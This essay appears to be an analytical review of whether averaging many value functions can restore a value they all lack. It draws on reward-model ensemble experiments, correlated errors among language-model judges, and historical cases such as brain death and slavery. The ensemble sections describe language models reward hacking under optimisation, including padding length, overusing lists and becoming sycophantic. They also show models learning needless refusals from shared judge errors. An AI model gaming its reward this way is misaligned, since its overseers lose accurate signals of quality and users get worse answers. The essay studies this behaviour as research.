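Real optimisers have limited power, and a spike does little harm until the optimiser is strong enough to find it. Suppose the crash starts with a probability of 0.1%, and the other three settings share the rest equally. The next table uses the exponential optimiser described earlier and the agent that scores the crash at 1.

| Optimising power k | Probability of a crash | Expected human value |
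|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 31% | 0.62 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.01 |

Anyone who watched the agent only up to a power of 10 would conclude that its values were fine and that it should have more power. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study this rise and fall in systems that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward, and propose a measure of how much performance on the true objective falls past the critical point. Cross and colleagues see the danger of optimising too far as a reason to prefer designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which choose from the better options instead of always taking the best.

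Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, accepts that a future optimised extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would be roughly worthless, unless those goals gave real weight to something exactly right. In some earlier informal notes, he asks how far this depends on the optimisation being extreme. It hardly does for a machine whose goal is paperclips, since even a half-hearted pursuit of them creates almost nothing that people value. But maximising average happiness and maximising total happiness are much closer goals, and it may take a wide search to find outcomes that separate them. He thinks that when two value systems are similar, the optimisation must be somewhat extreme, but leaves open how extreme.

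### Value systems that are not fragile

The same notes describe values to which the fragility claim doesn't apply. Anyone who wants at least one paperclip to exist will be content with a universe full of them. People who care mainly about preventing suffering may be fairly comfortable with a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks, because none of these suffers. A mind might also care to some extent about how well things go by other people's standards, in which case its optimum would also satisfy some of their values.

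How much those people would get depends on how the goods trade off against each other, as it did with misweighting. Suppose you value only a, and a mind with different values puts 10% of its weight on a and 90% on b. If a + b can be at most 10, you get no a. If a² + b² can be at most 100, you get about 1.1 units of a, compared with the 10 you would have chosen.

Many people worry less about fragility when power is spread among many agents. Carlsmith shares some of this intuition but has not found a convincing argument for it. Agents who bargain well may act as if they were maximising one merged value function, which would be a kind of average. If they divide the universe instead, one region may fill with paperclips, another with staples and a third with drawing pins. Under either arrangement, a value that all the agents lack is still missing.

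Carlsmith puts more hope in values that a system uses as a filter. A program that sorts photographs into cats and other things can have an odd concept of a cat and still classify nearly every picture correctly, but the oddity may dominate the result if someone asks for the most catlike image possible. He thinks honesty in a decent person resembles the sorting task. Such a person rules out dishonest options and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, without searching for the most honest act. An AI system with a slightly wrong concept of honesty might therefore behave well in practice if it used that concept only to reject options. He presents this as an intuition and says he would like to see more rigorous work on it.

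The railway example partly supports Carlsmith. Suppose an agent misjudges one setting of the junction's twenty switches. If it rejects every setting below a cutoff that half of them pass, then picks at random from the rest, it will crash the trains about once in 500,000 tries. An agent that picks the highest-scoring setting will crash them every time. But the filtering agent will also crash them every time if it tries to save electricity and the crash is the passing setting that uses the least. Carlsmith raises this difficulty himself: a system that cannot take one route to its goal may take the nearest one that its filter fails to block. Requiring each setting to pass ten filters would prevent the crash if at least one filter scored it correctly.

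## Experiments with groups of learned reward models

Researchers can use reward models, which are trained to score an AI system's outputs, to study whether real value functions differ enough to correct one another's mistakes.

To make a reward model, developers usually show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a model to give that answer the higher score. They then optimise a language model for the score. A reward model is therefore a learned value function, and nobody expects it to be fully correct. Researchers can combine several reward models into an ensemble, optimise a language model for the combined score, and read its answers to see which mistakes the ensemble has removed.

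Researchers optimise against a reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and researchers keep the one the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model step by step to make high-scoring answers more likely, and a penalty usually limits how far it moves from its original behaviour. With either method, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called reward hacking or overoptimisation.

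### What averaging gained

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, varied how much their reward models had in common. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, on a huge body of text at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set their starting values and the sample of text they saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task on a smaller set of examples, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size. Each ensemble had five reward models, which either shared one pretraining run or came from five different ones.

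In the three tasks, the reward models scored summaries of Reddit posts, replies from a helpful assistant, and the faithfulness of news summaries to their source articles.

The 25 models for a task were almost equally accurate on examples similar to their training data, but they made different choices. Given 16 candidate summaries of a Reddit post, two of the largest models picked the same one 57% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 40% if they didn't. Much of their error was therefore not shared, especially when the pretraining runs differed.

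The table shows how often an evaluator, a still larger reward model, scored the answers chosen by the largest reward models above unoptimised ones. The ensembles averaged their members' scores.

| Who chose the answer | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five with different pretrainings | 90.0% | 81.6% |

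Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. When the models had different pretrainings, these rules scored between 88.3% and 89.5% on the Reddit summaries. The lowest of these scores was still higher than that of any rule applied to models that shared a pretraining, so which models were combined mattered more than which rule combined them.

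The differences grew under reinforcement learning, which optimised harder. One comparison used the smallest reward models to train the assistant, first with a fairly strong penalty for straying and then with a penalty a quarter as large. With the smaller penalty, the evaluator's average score for the assistant fell from 1.43 to −0.35 under single reward models, from 1.50 to 0.04 under the average of five models with the same pretraining, and only from 1.51 to 1.22 under the average of five with different pretrainings.

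### Habits that averaging did not remove

Averaging still left five kinds of reward hacking, which the team found by comparing the trained language models' outputs with the original human comparisons.

In the human comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Three of the five reward models produced this result on their own, and so did the average of all five.

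Training doubled the length of summaries of Reddit posts and the length of the longest passage copied from the post. Some of the extra copying may follow from the extra length. People had slightly preferred summaries that were longer and copied more, and training exaggerated both preferences far beyond anything in the data.

Summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers. This happened under every member of the ensemble.

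In most of these cases, the reward models all gave a feature the wrong weight. Length has some value in a summary, for example, but the models gave it too much. The lists are harder to explain because people hadn't favoured them, so checking the human comparisons for a bias towards lists would have found nothing. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members of an ensemble disagree about borderline cases but extrapolate in the same wrong direction on answers far from their training examples. An optimiser moves the answers away from those examples.

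The news summaries come closer to a shared omission. Their reward models scored only whether a summary followed from the article, so informativeness was missing from every input to the ensemble. A summary that says less has fewer chances to be wrong, and optimisation made the summaries less informative, as one would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem. Ensembles brought only small gains on this task, and it made little difference whether their members shared a pretraining run. The penalty for straying from the starting model may have kept the summaries from shrinking further.

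The researchers traced these habits only in ensembles that averaged their members' scores. A stricter rule might have reduced the use of lists, if the other two members scored them lower. It could hardly have kept the summaries short, because they grew longer under every member.

Newer reward models have some of the same faults. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models, including the best available, and still found problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It also found that scores depended on the order of the answers and favoured the styles of particular language models.

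### Why another team found larger gains

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that ensembles improved final performance in best-of-n experiments by up to 30%, and by up to 75% when the training labels contained mistakes.

The experiments used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled the better of two answers, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on these labels. The gold model then scored the answers that optimisation produced. In some experiments, the researchers also reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree with one another at about that rate.

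The five members of each ensemble shared a pretrained model and a set of labels, and differed only in the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. Besides the mean, Coste and colleagues tested two more cautious rules, one that took the lowest score and one that subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Both cautious rules prevented overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, while using the mean still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the initial model.

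Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human comparisons, noted that their results were more negative. This may be because the gold-model design made more of the error specific to individual reward models, leaving more for the ensemble to remove.

The results with reversed labels support this explanation. Random reversals don't consistently favour long answers or lists, so the reward models don't learn a shared bias from them. All five members were trained on the same reversed labels, but they seem to have fitted them differently. Coste and colleagues found that the members' scores varied much more with noisy labels, from the start of optimisation. The larger gain with noisy labels is also consistent with this explanation.

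Other parts of the design count against it. Ensembles still helped by up to 30% when no labels were reversed. The members also had the same pretraining, which should have given them more errors in common. Ensembles with shared pretraining were the less effective kind in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

The gold model itself probably explains some of the difference. Suppose people prefer short answers but the gold model scores long ones higher. All five reward models will learn to do the same, and the language model will write long answers. The gold model will then give these answers high scores, so the experiment will record a success. The results won't show any mistake that the reward models inherit from the gold model.

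Eisenstein and colleagues had a similar problem with their main evaluator, which was trained on the same human comparisons as their reward models. They therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, as an evaluator. Its judgments showed more reward hacking than the main evaluator's did.

So the explanation seems partly right. The noisy labels did add private error, but scoring with the gold model also hid some of the shared error, and nobody has varied the two separately. Coste and colleagues also optimised harder, searching through up to 12,500 answers per question compared with at most 64 in the other study, so their single reward models had more chances to fail. Their percentages measure changes in the gold model's score, so they can't be compared directly with the win rates in the table.

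A follow-up, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), again found that ensembles help, but it doesn't settle the matter because it again used a large reward model as the ground truth.

*Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) provides better evidence for averaging. It studies image inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture, using reward models with visibly different biases about brightness, composition and colour. Averaging their preferences gave the best results across several benchmarks and evaluators, probably because the biases partly cancelled.

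### Whether different developers make different mistakes

The models in these ensembles were closely related. A natural remedy is to combine models from different companies, and many developers now do this with language-model judges, which are general-purpose language models prompted to grade answers.

Models from different companies share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compares 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models tested on another set of questions, most with ten options, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

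Having the same developer raised agreement by only 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second, after allowing for other differences. Accuracy mattered more. On the first set, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models. A panel of the best models from several companies will therefore gain a little independence from having different developers but lose more because its models are so accurate.

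Chance may be too low a standard here, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two people who had never met would often pick the same one. But the effect on averaging is the same whatever makes the errors coincide.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports an extreme case in which all 37 models tested chose the same wrong answer out of nine. That question was one of 160, out of more than 12,000, that every model got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

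For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but the models that did were often outvoted. Most of the group's errors therefore resemble misweighting more than omission.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families. Each judge decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. By the formula for correlated errors, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates should have been right about 94% of the time. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

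All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy, even when they could use the correct answers. Panels of human annotators were more independent, equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on Kohli's three sets of questions.

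The comparison with the best judge is slightly unfair to the panel, because nobody knows which judge is best without an answer key. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the items, so the vote was on average 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges shared errors even across different model families, prompt styles and training seeds. Ten openly available judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Model family made a clear difference on one dataset, but ten judges there were still equivalent to only about 3.4 independent ones.

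Shared errors can also affect people who never see the scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulates 20 firms that each use a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same kind of job and interview the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so good independent screeners would have rejected them too.

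### How far to trust measurements of shared error

Nobody could have told from the planners' matching scores that all five had left out variety. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general version of this for groups of judges. If every judge adds the same bonus for length, the scores are exactly what we would expect if long answers really were better. Detecting the shared error requires a standard of quality from outside the group.

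That outside standard can also contain mistakes. If an answer key is wrong and ten judges are right, all ten will seem to have made the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in the standard looks exactly like an error shared by every judge. They suggest using two standards that are unlikely to be wrong on the same items, such as a program that checks answers exactly and a judge from outside the ensemble.

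Such mistakes can be common. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, audited the answers to three popular sets of trivia questions. Of the answers the audit counted as right, the answer key marked 37 to 39% wrong in one set, often because they were worded differently, and 4 to 13% wrong in the other two. Some of the agreement on "wrong" answers in the earlier studies may therefore be agreement on right ones. This is unlikely to account for most of the agreement, because the judges in Kohli's study still fell far short of independence when the standard was the majority view of 100 people.

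### A shared doubt about vanished countries

Yue and Vance also studied what happens when a language model learns from judges that share a mistake. They trained two models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to answer trivia questions or to say "I don't know" when unsure. An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned half a point.

Lenient judges accepted too many wrong answers, so the researchers made them stricter. At the strictest setting, judges from four laboratories rejected correct answers about the capitals of countries that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia, though they mostly rated these answers as very likely correct. One judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being correct as the capital of the Roman Republic, but it accepted only answers rated above 98%.

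Before training, Llama, one of the trained models, could name 187 such capitals. After training with any of the four judges, it refused to name 89 to 98% of them, though it still answered nearly all questions about the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 95% of the refused capitals right, so training had not erased the answers.

A majority vote did not help, because the judges often rejected the same correct answers. On one set of questions, 76 to 88% of the correct answers that one judge rejected were also rejected by at least two of the other three. Training with a vote of five judges removed 85% of the capitals from one model's answers and 95% from the other's.

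Only 12 of the 750 training questions produced correct answers about former capitals. The researchers copied one judge's verdicts and changed only those 12. With none of the 12 rejected, Llama refused 31% of the former capitals on new questions. It refused 85% with four rejected and 97% with all 12 rejected, so a small doubt shared by the judges became a nearly complete refusal in the model trained on their verdicts.

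The judges' strictness explains part of the effect. Random rejections that made the models abstain equally often removed 50% of the former capitals for Llama and 19% for Qwen. At a milder setting, where each judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, two judges removed about 40% of the capitals from Llama's answers, while the other two removed only 3% and 7%. A vote might work better at this setting because the judges seem to have less in common.

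Training with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also avoided the problem, and neither model lost any of these capitals. For this mistake, one stronger judge worked better than a vote of five weaker ones.

Yue and Vance point out that the loss is easy to miss. Overall accuracy and the share of refusals looked much the same as in models trained with equally frequent random rejections, so someone who didn't break the refusals down by type of question would have noticed nothing unusual.

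### Programs written from one specification

Engineers met the same problem in the 1980s, when some hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

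Researchers asked students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They gave the students the same specification, told them not to discuss the project, and then ran the 27 finished programs on a million random tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed together. The engineer Jack Ganssle quotes Knight and Leveson's conclusion that a model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". Supporters of the voting method objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing the study inaccurately.

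The students had not copied one another's mistakes, but they gave surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest. People who work separately can still make mistakes in the same places because those places are difficult.

To decide whether a program had failed, Knight and Leveson compared its output with that of a 28th program, also called "gold". This program came from an earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute, where it had been tested several million times. They acknowledge that a fault shared by all 28 programs would have gone undetected, though they think such a fault very unlikely.

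### Whether a missing moral value would show up

That possibility matters much more for values than for radar data. As with Yudkowsky's three minds, only people who don't share a gap can notice it. The researchers saw that the summaries were too long because they themselves didn't want summaries that long.

The experiments mostly found errors of style, such as excessive length and unnecessary lists, or errors on narrow matters of fact, such as a refusal to name the capital of Yugoslavia. These errors make a model annoying or less useful, but none of the experiments involves a moral consideration that every model lacks. The reward models for news summaries did lack a component completely, but the researchers had chosen a score that measured only faithfulness, and the omission was obvious.

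A more direct test would create the omission deliberately. For example, researchers could remove every case that depends on privacy from the human comparisons and train several reward models on the rest. They could then optimise the average score and ask people who care about privacy to read the results. The reward models might still have learned to give privacy some weight during pretraining, since people write about it so often, and the experiment would also measure how much this makes up for the missing comparisons. It would not show how often whole groups of people leave out a value in practice.

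## Historical and survey evidence of values that whole populations lacked or underweighted

Learning how often whole groups leave out a value requires studying people instead of reward models. The best evidence comes from times when a gap in a group's values opened or was discovered. This happened when computers made new kinds of mind seem possible, when ventilators kept hearts beating after the brain had stopped working, and when psychologists found that a popular questionnaire had combined two ideas of fairness.

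### New beings: digital minds

If a computer program could suffer, its suffering would be a component of value that nobody in 1800 had reason to consider. People today have begun to consider it but disagree about how much it should count.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things, such as sounds or pain, from one's own point of view. The median researcher thought there was a 1% chance that some AI system already had it, and the median member of the public thought there was a 5% chance. For 2100, the medians were 70% for researchers and 60% for the public.

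The team then asked how people should treat an AI system if they were confident that it had such experience. Strong majorities in both groups wanted to hold it accountable for its actions and expect honesty from it, but both groups were largely divided on whether to protect its welfare for its own sake. Support for protecting such systems was far lower than support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses. Only 49% of the public and 35% of the researchers agreed that it should have what the survey called computing rights, such as access to energy and maintenance.

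An average of these answers would give digital minds some weight, so their welfare is not a shared omission among Americans. But answers to another of the team's questions suggest how it could become one. The median researcher would need to be 65% confident that a system had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration, and the median member of the public 67%. Someone with a threshold of 65% who sees a 30% chance that a system can suffer will give its suffering no weight. If everyone reasoned this way, every value function in the average would give that suffering zero weight, even though everyone had thought about the question. The thresholds varied widely, however, so some people would give the system weight at much lower odds.

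The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey has tracked American opinion since 2021. For its third wave, in late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis asked 1,099 adults chosen to match the census and 1,510 adults recruited through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, the same questions (*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, 2026).

| Answer | Census-matched sample | Prolific sample |
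|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs already exist | 17% | 11% |
| They do not exist yet | 45% | 64% |
| Not sure whether they exist | 38% | 25% |
| Sentient AIs are possible | 35% | 41% |
| They are not possible | 25% | 25% |
| Not sure whether they are possible | 40% | 34% |
| Developing sentient AI should be banned | 66% | 57% |

The samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's items. The Prolific participants had more experience with AI and showed less moral concern for it. Differences in age, income, politics and the other characteristics examined explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern. Averaging the values of Prolific users would therefore underweight digital minds relative to the wider public, and adjusting for demographics would not fix this.

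Survey results also seem to depend heavily on how questions are worded and how undecided people are counted. In the census-matched AIMS sample, 66% supported a ban, while only 31% of the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Pauketat and colleagues excluded people with no opinion from the AIMS percentage, while Dreksler and colleagues used a five-point scale with a midpoint.

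Surveys on legal rights show a similar contrast. In the 2023 wave of AIMS, 38% of respondents supported legal rights for sentient AIs. In a June 2026 poll of registered voters, 77% said AI should always be a tool controlled by humans, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood (The Center Square, *Poll*, 2026). This doesn't show that concern collapsed in three years, because the 2026 question was about "advanced" systems and the AIMS question was about sentient ones. A voter could consistently think that a sentient AI would deserve rights and that no AI will ever be sentient. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) describes a significant rise in moral concern between the first two AIMS waves, in 2021 and 2023.

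All these respondents were human. If digital minds ever have preferences of their own, a survey of humans will reflect those preferences only as far as humans care about them. Researchers also cannot ask about a kind of being that nobody has imagined yet.

### Unfamiliar circumstances: the ventilator

For most of history, a person's heart, lungs and brain stopped working within minutes of one another. A doctor could tell whether a patient had died by checking for breath and a pulse, so it made no practical difference whether people valued the beating heart or the capacity for consciousness. Physicians in the 1790s did argue about whether a guillotined head stayed conscious for a moment, but no decision about a patient's care depended on the answer.

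During a polio epidemic in Copenhagen in 1952, the anaesthetist Bjørn Ibsen kept patients alive by having medical students squeeze air into their lungs by hand. Mechanical ventilators soon replaced the students. By supplying the blood with oxygen, a ventilator can keep the heart beating after the brain has permanently stopped working. In 1959 the French physicians Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described 23 patients in this condition, which they called a state beyond coma.

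In 1968, a Harvard Medical School committee of ten doctors, a lawyer, a theologian and a historian of science proposed that patients whose brains had permanently stopped functioning should count as dead. Under the criteria in its report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, the patient had to be unresponsive even to intense pain, have no reflexes, and not breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity helped confirm the diagnosis. Doctors had to rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs, which can imitate the condition, and repeat the tests at least 24 hours later.

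The committee gave practical reasons for the change. Patients whose brains would never recover were a burden on their families and on hospitals short of beds, and outdated criteria for death could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplant. Surgeons had performed the first human heart transplant only eight months earlier.

In 1900, a heartbeat was a reliable sign that the brain was working. Suppose a researcher that year had asked a thousand people when a person is dead and combined their answers into a rule. The rule would have worked almost perfectly at the time, but a doctor who followed it in 1960 would have treated patients as alive when their hearts were beating but their brains no longer worked. Asking a million people instead of a thousand would not have changed this.

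It is harder to say whether those people lacked a value. Perhaps they had always cared about consciousness and used the heartbeat as a sign of it, in which case only the sign became unreliable. But if everyone had shared that view, we would expect them to agree once ventilators came into use, and instead they divided. Japan did not legally recognize brain death until 1997, and at first did so mainly for organ donors. New Jersey lets families reject the diagnosis on religious grounds. When doctors in California declared a girl, Jahi McMath, dead in 2013, her family moved her to New Jersey, where she remained on a ventilator until 2018. The Harvard committee may have supplied an answer where many people had none. If so, a better method of averaging could not have recovered one from the older opinions.

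### Unarticulated values: two kinds of fairness

Psychologists have used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to measure what very large numbers of people care about morally. The original version had 30 scored items, six each on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The fairness items dealt mostly with justice in general, rights and equal treatment, and none was designed to separately measure support for the idea that people should get what they have earned.

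Suppose two people own a bakery where one employee makes twice as many loaves as another. The first owner wants to pay both employees the same, and the second wants to pay them by the loaf. Both strongly agree that justice matters and that nobody should act unfairly, so they score the same on survey questions about fairness in general. The average of a million such answers would be the same in a country of people like the first owner as in a country of people like the second. The answers contain no information about this difference, so by the proof about scores, no rule for combining them can recover it.

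Jonathan Haidt, one of the psychologists behind the questionnaire, recalls in *The Righteous Mind* (2012) that messages from conservative readers helped him see the problem. These readers cared about fairness, but to them it meant that people who work hard should keep the rewards. *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt, Graham and colleagues, 2023) introduced a new version with separate scales for equality and proportionality. In one of the paper's studies, 3,902 people in 19 populations answered it. Factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, showed that the two scales measured different things.

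Factor analysis could separate equality from proportionality only after someone had written items about both, because it can't find a dimension that none of the questions touch on. The new questionnaire still has no scale for liberty, which Haidt had already proposed as a further moral foundation, so averaging the answers would reveal little about how much people mind being ordered about.

The researchers' questionnaire left out a value that respondents held. Because respondents complained, the gap was fairly easy to repair. People are less likely to write in when a questionnaire omits a freedom they have always had, such as the siblings' freedom to get up when they please.

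### Williams's two arguments

Three cases can't show how common such gaps are. Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our own society is probably doing something terrible without realising it. Williams uses "moral catastrophe" to mean wrongdoing that is serious, large in scale and the responsibility of many people. The harm must be closer to death or slavery than to an insult, and Williams has in mind wrongs comparable to victimising around a million people a year.

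One argument is inductive. Almost every society in history has oppressed people on grounds such as race, sex or religion, launched needless wars or routinely tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible sincerely believed they were right. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. They could see how much progress they had made but not how much remained, and Williams thinks the same is true of us. It would be a remarkable coincidence if we were the first generation to get everything right. The first such generation would probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but Williams's parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

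The other argument, which Williams calls disjunctive, doesn't depend on history. There are many ways to be badly wrong, about abortion, farm animals, prisons, world poverty and much else. If you are 95% confident on each of 15 independent questions that your society is not committing a catastrophe, the chance that it is right on all of them is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46.

So it is more likely than not that at least one catastrophe is under way. Williams considers this estimate conservative, because the full list would be much longer and some items deserve a probability above 5%.

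The result depends on the confidence assigned to each question and on how the possible mistakes are related. With 99% confidence on each question, the chance of being right on all 15 rises to 86%. Some mistakes exclude each other, since a society can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 excluded one another, the chance of avoiding every one would fall to 25%, at 95% confidence on each question. A common source of error raises that chance, up to 95% in the extreme case where a society is right about everything or wrong about everything. At 95% confidence, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.75 however the mistakes are related. A common source therefore makes a society less likely to commit any catastrophe at all, but more likely to commit several together.

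People already argue publicly about every item on Williams's list. Somebody gives each one weight, so if we are wrong about them, we are misweighting them. Williams also considers "a genuine blind spot", an issue that nobody has raised. In Williams's example, each human skull might contain two minds, with one hemisphere of the brain giving orders to the other, so that America would have 300 million slaves whom nobody has noticed. But Thomas Nagel had discussed the idea of two minds in one brain in 1971, as Williams mentions, so even this obscure issue had already been raised.

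### The critics whom Aristotle answered

Slavery is one of the strongest examples for the inductive argument, though some people objected to it even in ancient Greece. Aristotle reports in the *Politics* that some people think slavery is contrary to nature. They say that only law makes one man a slave and another free, and that slavery is unjust because it rests on force. He then argues against them. An ancient commentator credits the orator Alcidamas, who lived around the same time, with saying that nature has made nobody a slave.

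Other wrongs on Williams's list had critics too. In 1511 the friar Antonio de Montesinos asked Spanish colonists on Hispaniola whether the people they were working to death were not human beings too. The Jesuit Friedrich Spee published a book in 1631 against torturing people accused of witchcraft.

Slaves in Athens also knew that freedom was worth having. Historians disagree about how many there were, but most think they made up a substantial share of the population. An average over everyone who lived there would have given considerable weight to the slaves' wish to be free. In an average over citizens alone, the only objections to slavery would have come from the few who agreed with Aristotle's opponents. The consideration was missing mainly because slaves' values weren't counted. That isn't quite the whole explanation, since people can object to their own slavery without thinking that nobody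 should be a slave, and some freed slaves in the ancient world went on to own slaves.

Williams's description of American slaveholders before the Civil War also fits underweighting better than omission. They correctly expected abolition to damage their economy and disrupt their way of life, but mistakenly thought these harms could outweigh the wrong they did to the people they enslaved.

Underweighting a value can do as much harm as lacking it. Slavery remained legal in much of the world for more than two thousand years after Aristotle recorded the case against it. But unlike an absent value, a rare one can be found by reading individual opinions. A researcher who read the opinions of Aristotle's contemporaries one by one could have found the critics of slavery. The inductive argument is therefore good evidence that majorities misweight important values, but much weaker evidence that whole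 populations lack them.

The historical record could make total omissions look rarer than they were, because a question that nobody asked left none of the speeches and pamphlets that a dispute leaves behind. Later generations can discover such an omission only if they start to value something, search the past for anyone who shared their concern, and find nobody.

The survival of species may come close. Until Georges Cuvier argued from fossil elephants in 1796 that whole species had vanished, many naturalists thought extinction didn't happen. Thomas Jefferson, who knew of mammoth bones, wrote that nature had never let any kind of animal die out. People who thought extinction impossible had no reason to value preventing it. As with the ventilator, the thing in question had never seemed to vary, and the gap in people's values came from a gap in their knowledge.

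Another objection is that the induction assumes we are right and our ancestors were wrong. If moral opinion just drifted from century to century, every generation would find most earlier ones at fault, and there would be no error for us to inherit. Williams replies that no adequate moral theory could condone what those societies did, but he writes mainly for readers who believe that moral facts exist. Readers who don't will ask what it could mean for a whole society to lack a value.

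### By what standard a value is missing

*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) distinguishes several standards that one might try to make an AI system follow, including what people actually prefer, what they would prefer with full information and sound reasoning, and what is right according to the true moral theory. The proof that averaging can't restore a missing component holds under all of these standards, but whether any value is missing depends on which standard is used.

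If value is whatever people now prefer, then something they all ignore has no value, and the five planners who didn't care about variety made no mistake when they chose the dull town. One attraction of this view is that social scientists have good methods for measuring preferences, but nobody has one for measuring moral truth. Another is that it gives nobody a licence to overrule an entire population for a good that none of its members recognises. People have abused that licence before, and Williams's examples include colonisers who were proud of spreading "civilisation".

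The view also allows for correction. Dale and Saad point out that people may prefer their choices to reflect the best available evidence or to follow certain experts' advice. If the planners want a town that its residents will enjoy living in, plan C fails by the planners' own present preferences, even if they don't know it yet. Much also depends on whose preferences count. Dale and Saad mention a version that counts every being whose interests matter morally. If digital minds turned out to be such beings, then under that version humans who all ignored them would be leaving something out.

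The view that present preferences settle what is good has a serious problem. Some people are sadists, and majorities have sometimes wanted terrible things. On this view, the abolition of slavery replaced one set of preferences with another but did not correct a mistake.

A second standard is what people would endorse if they were better informed and thought clearly. By this standard, a value is missing when people ignore something they would care about if they understood their situation. This explains why the planners were wrong, since a month in the dull town would have changed their minds. It also explains how people in 1900 could have been wrong about patients on ventilators without ever having thought about them. And it leaves authority over values with the people who hold them, so it doesn't require moral facts that are independent of what anyone thinks. The philosopher Sharon Street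 defends a view of this kind, called constructivism, on which moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would produce from the moral attitudes people actually have.

But well-informed people may still disagree. Doctors and philosophers who know all the relevant physiology still dispute whether a brain-dead patient is dead, so there may be no single judgment that everyone would reach. Informed judgment also depends on the values people start with. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom could learn every fact about its endless replay and still find nothing wrong with it. If a whole population lacked some value and never came to endorse it, however much they learned, they would have missed nothing by the standard of informed judgment.

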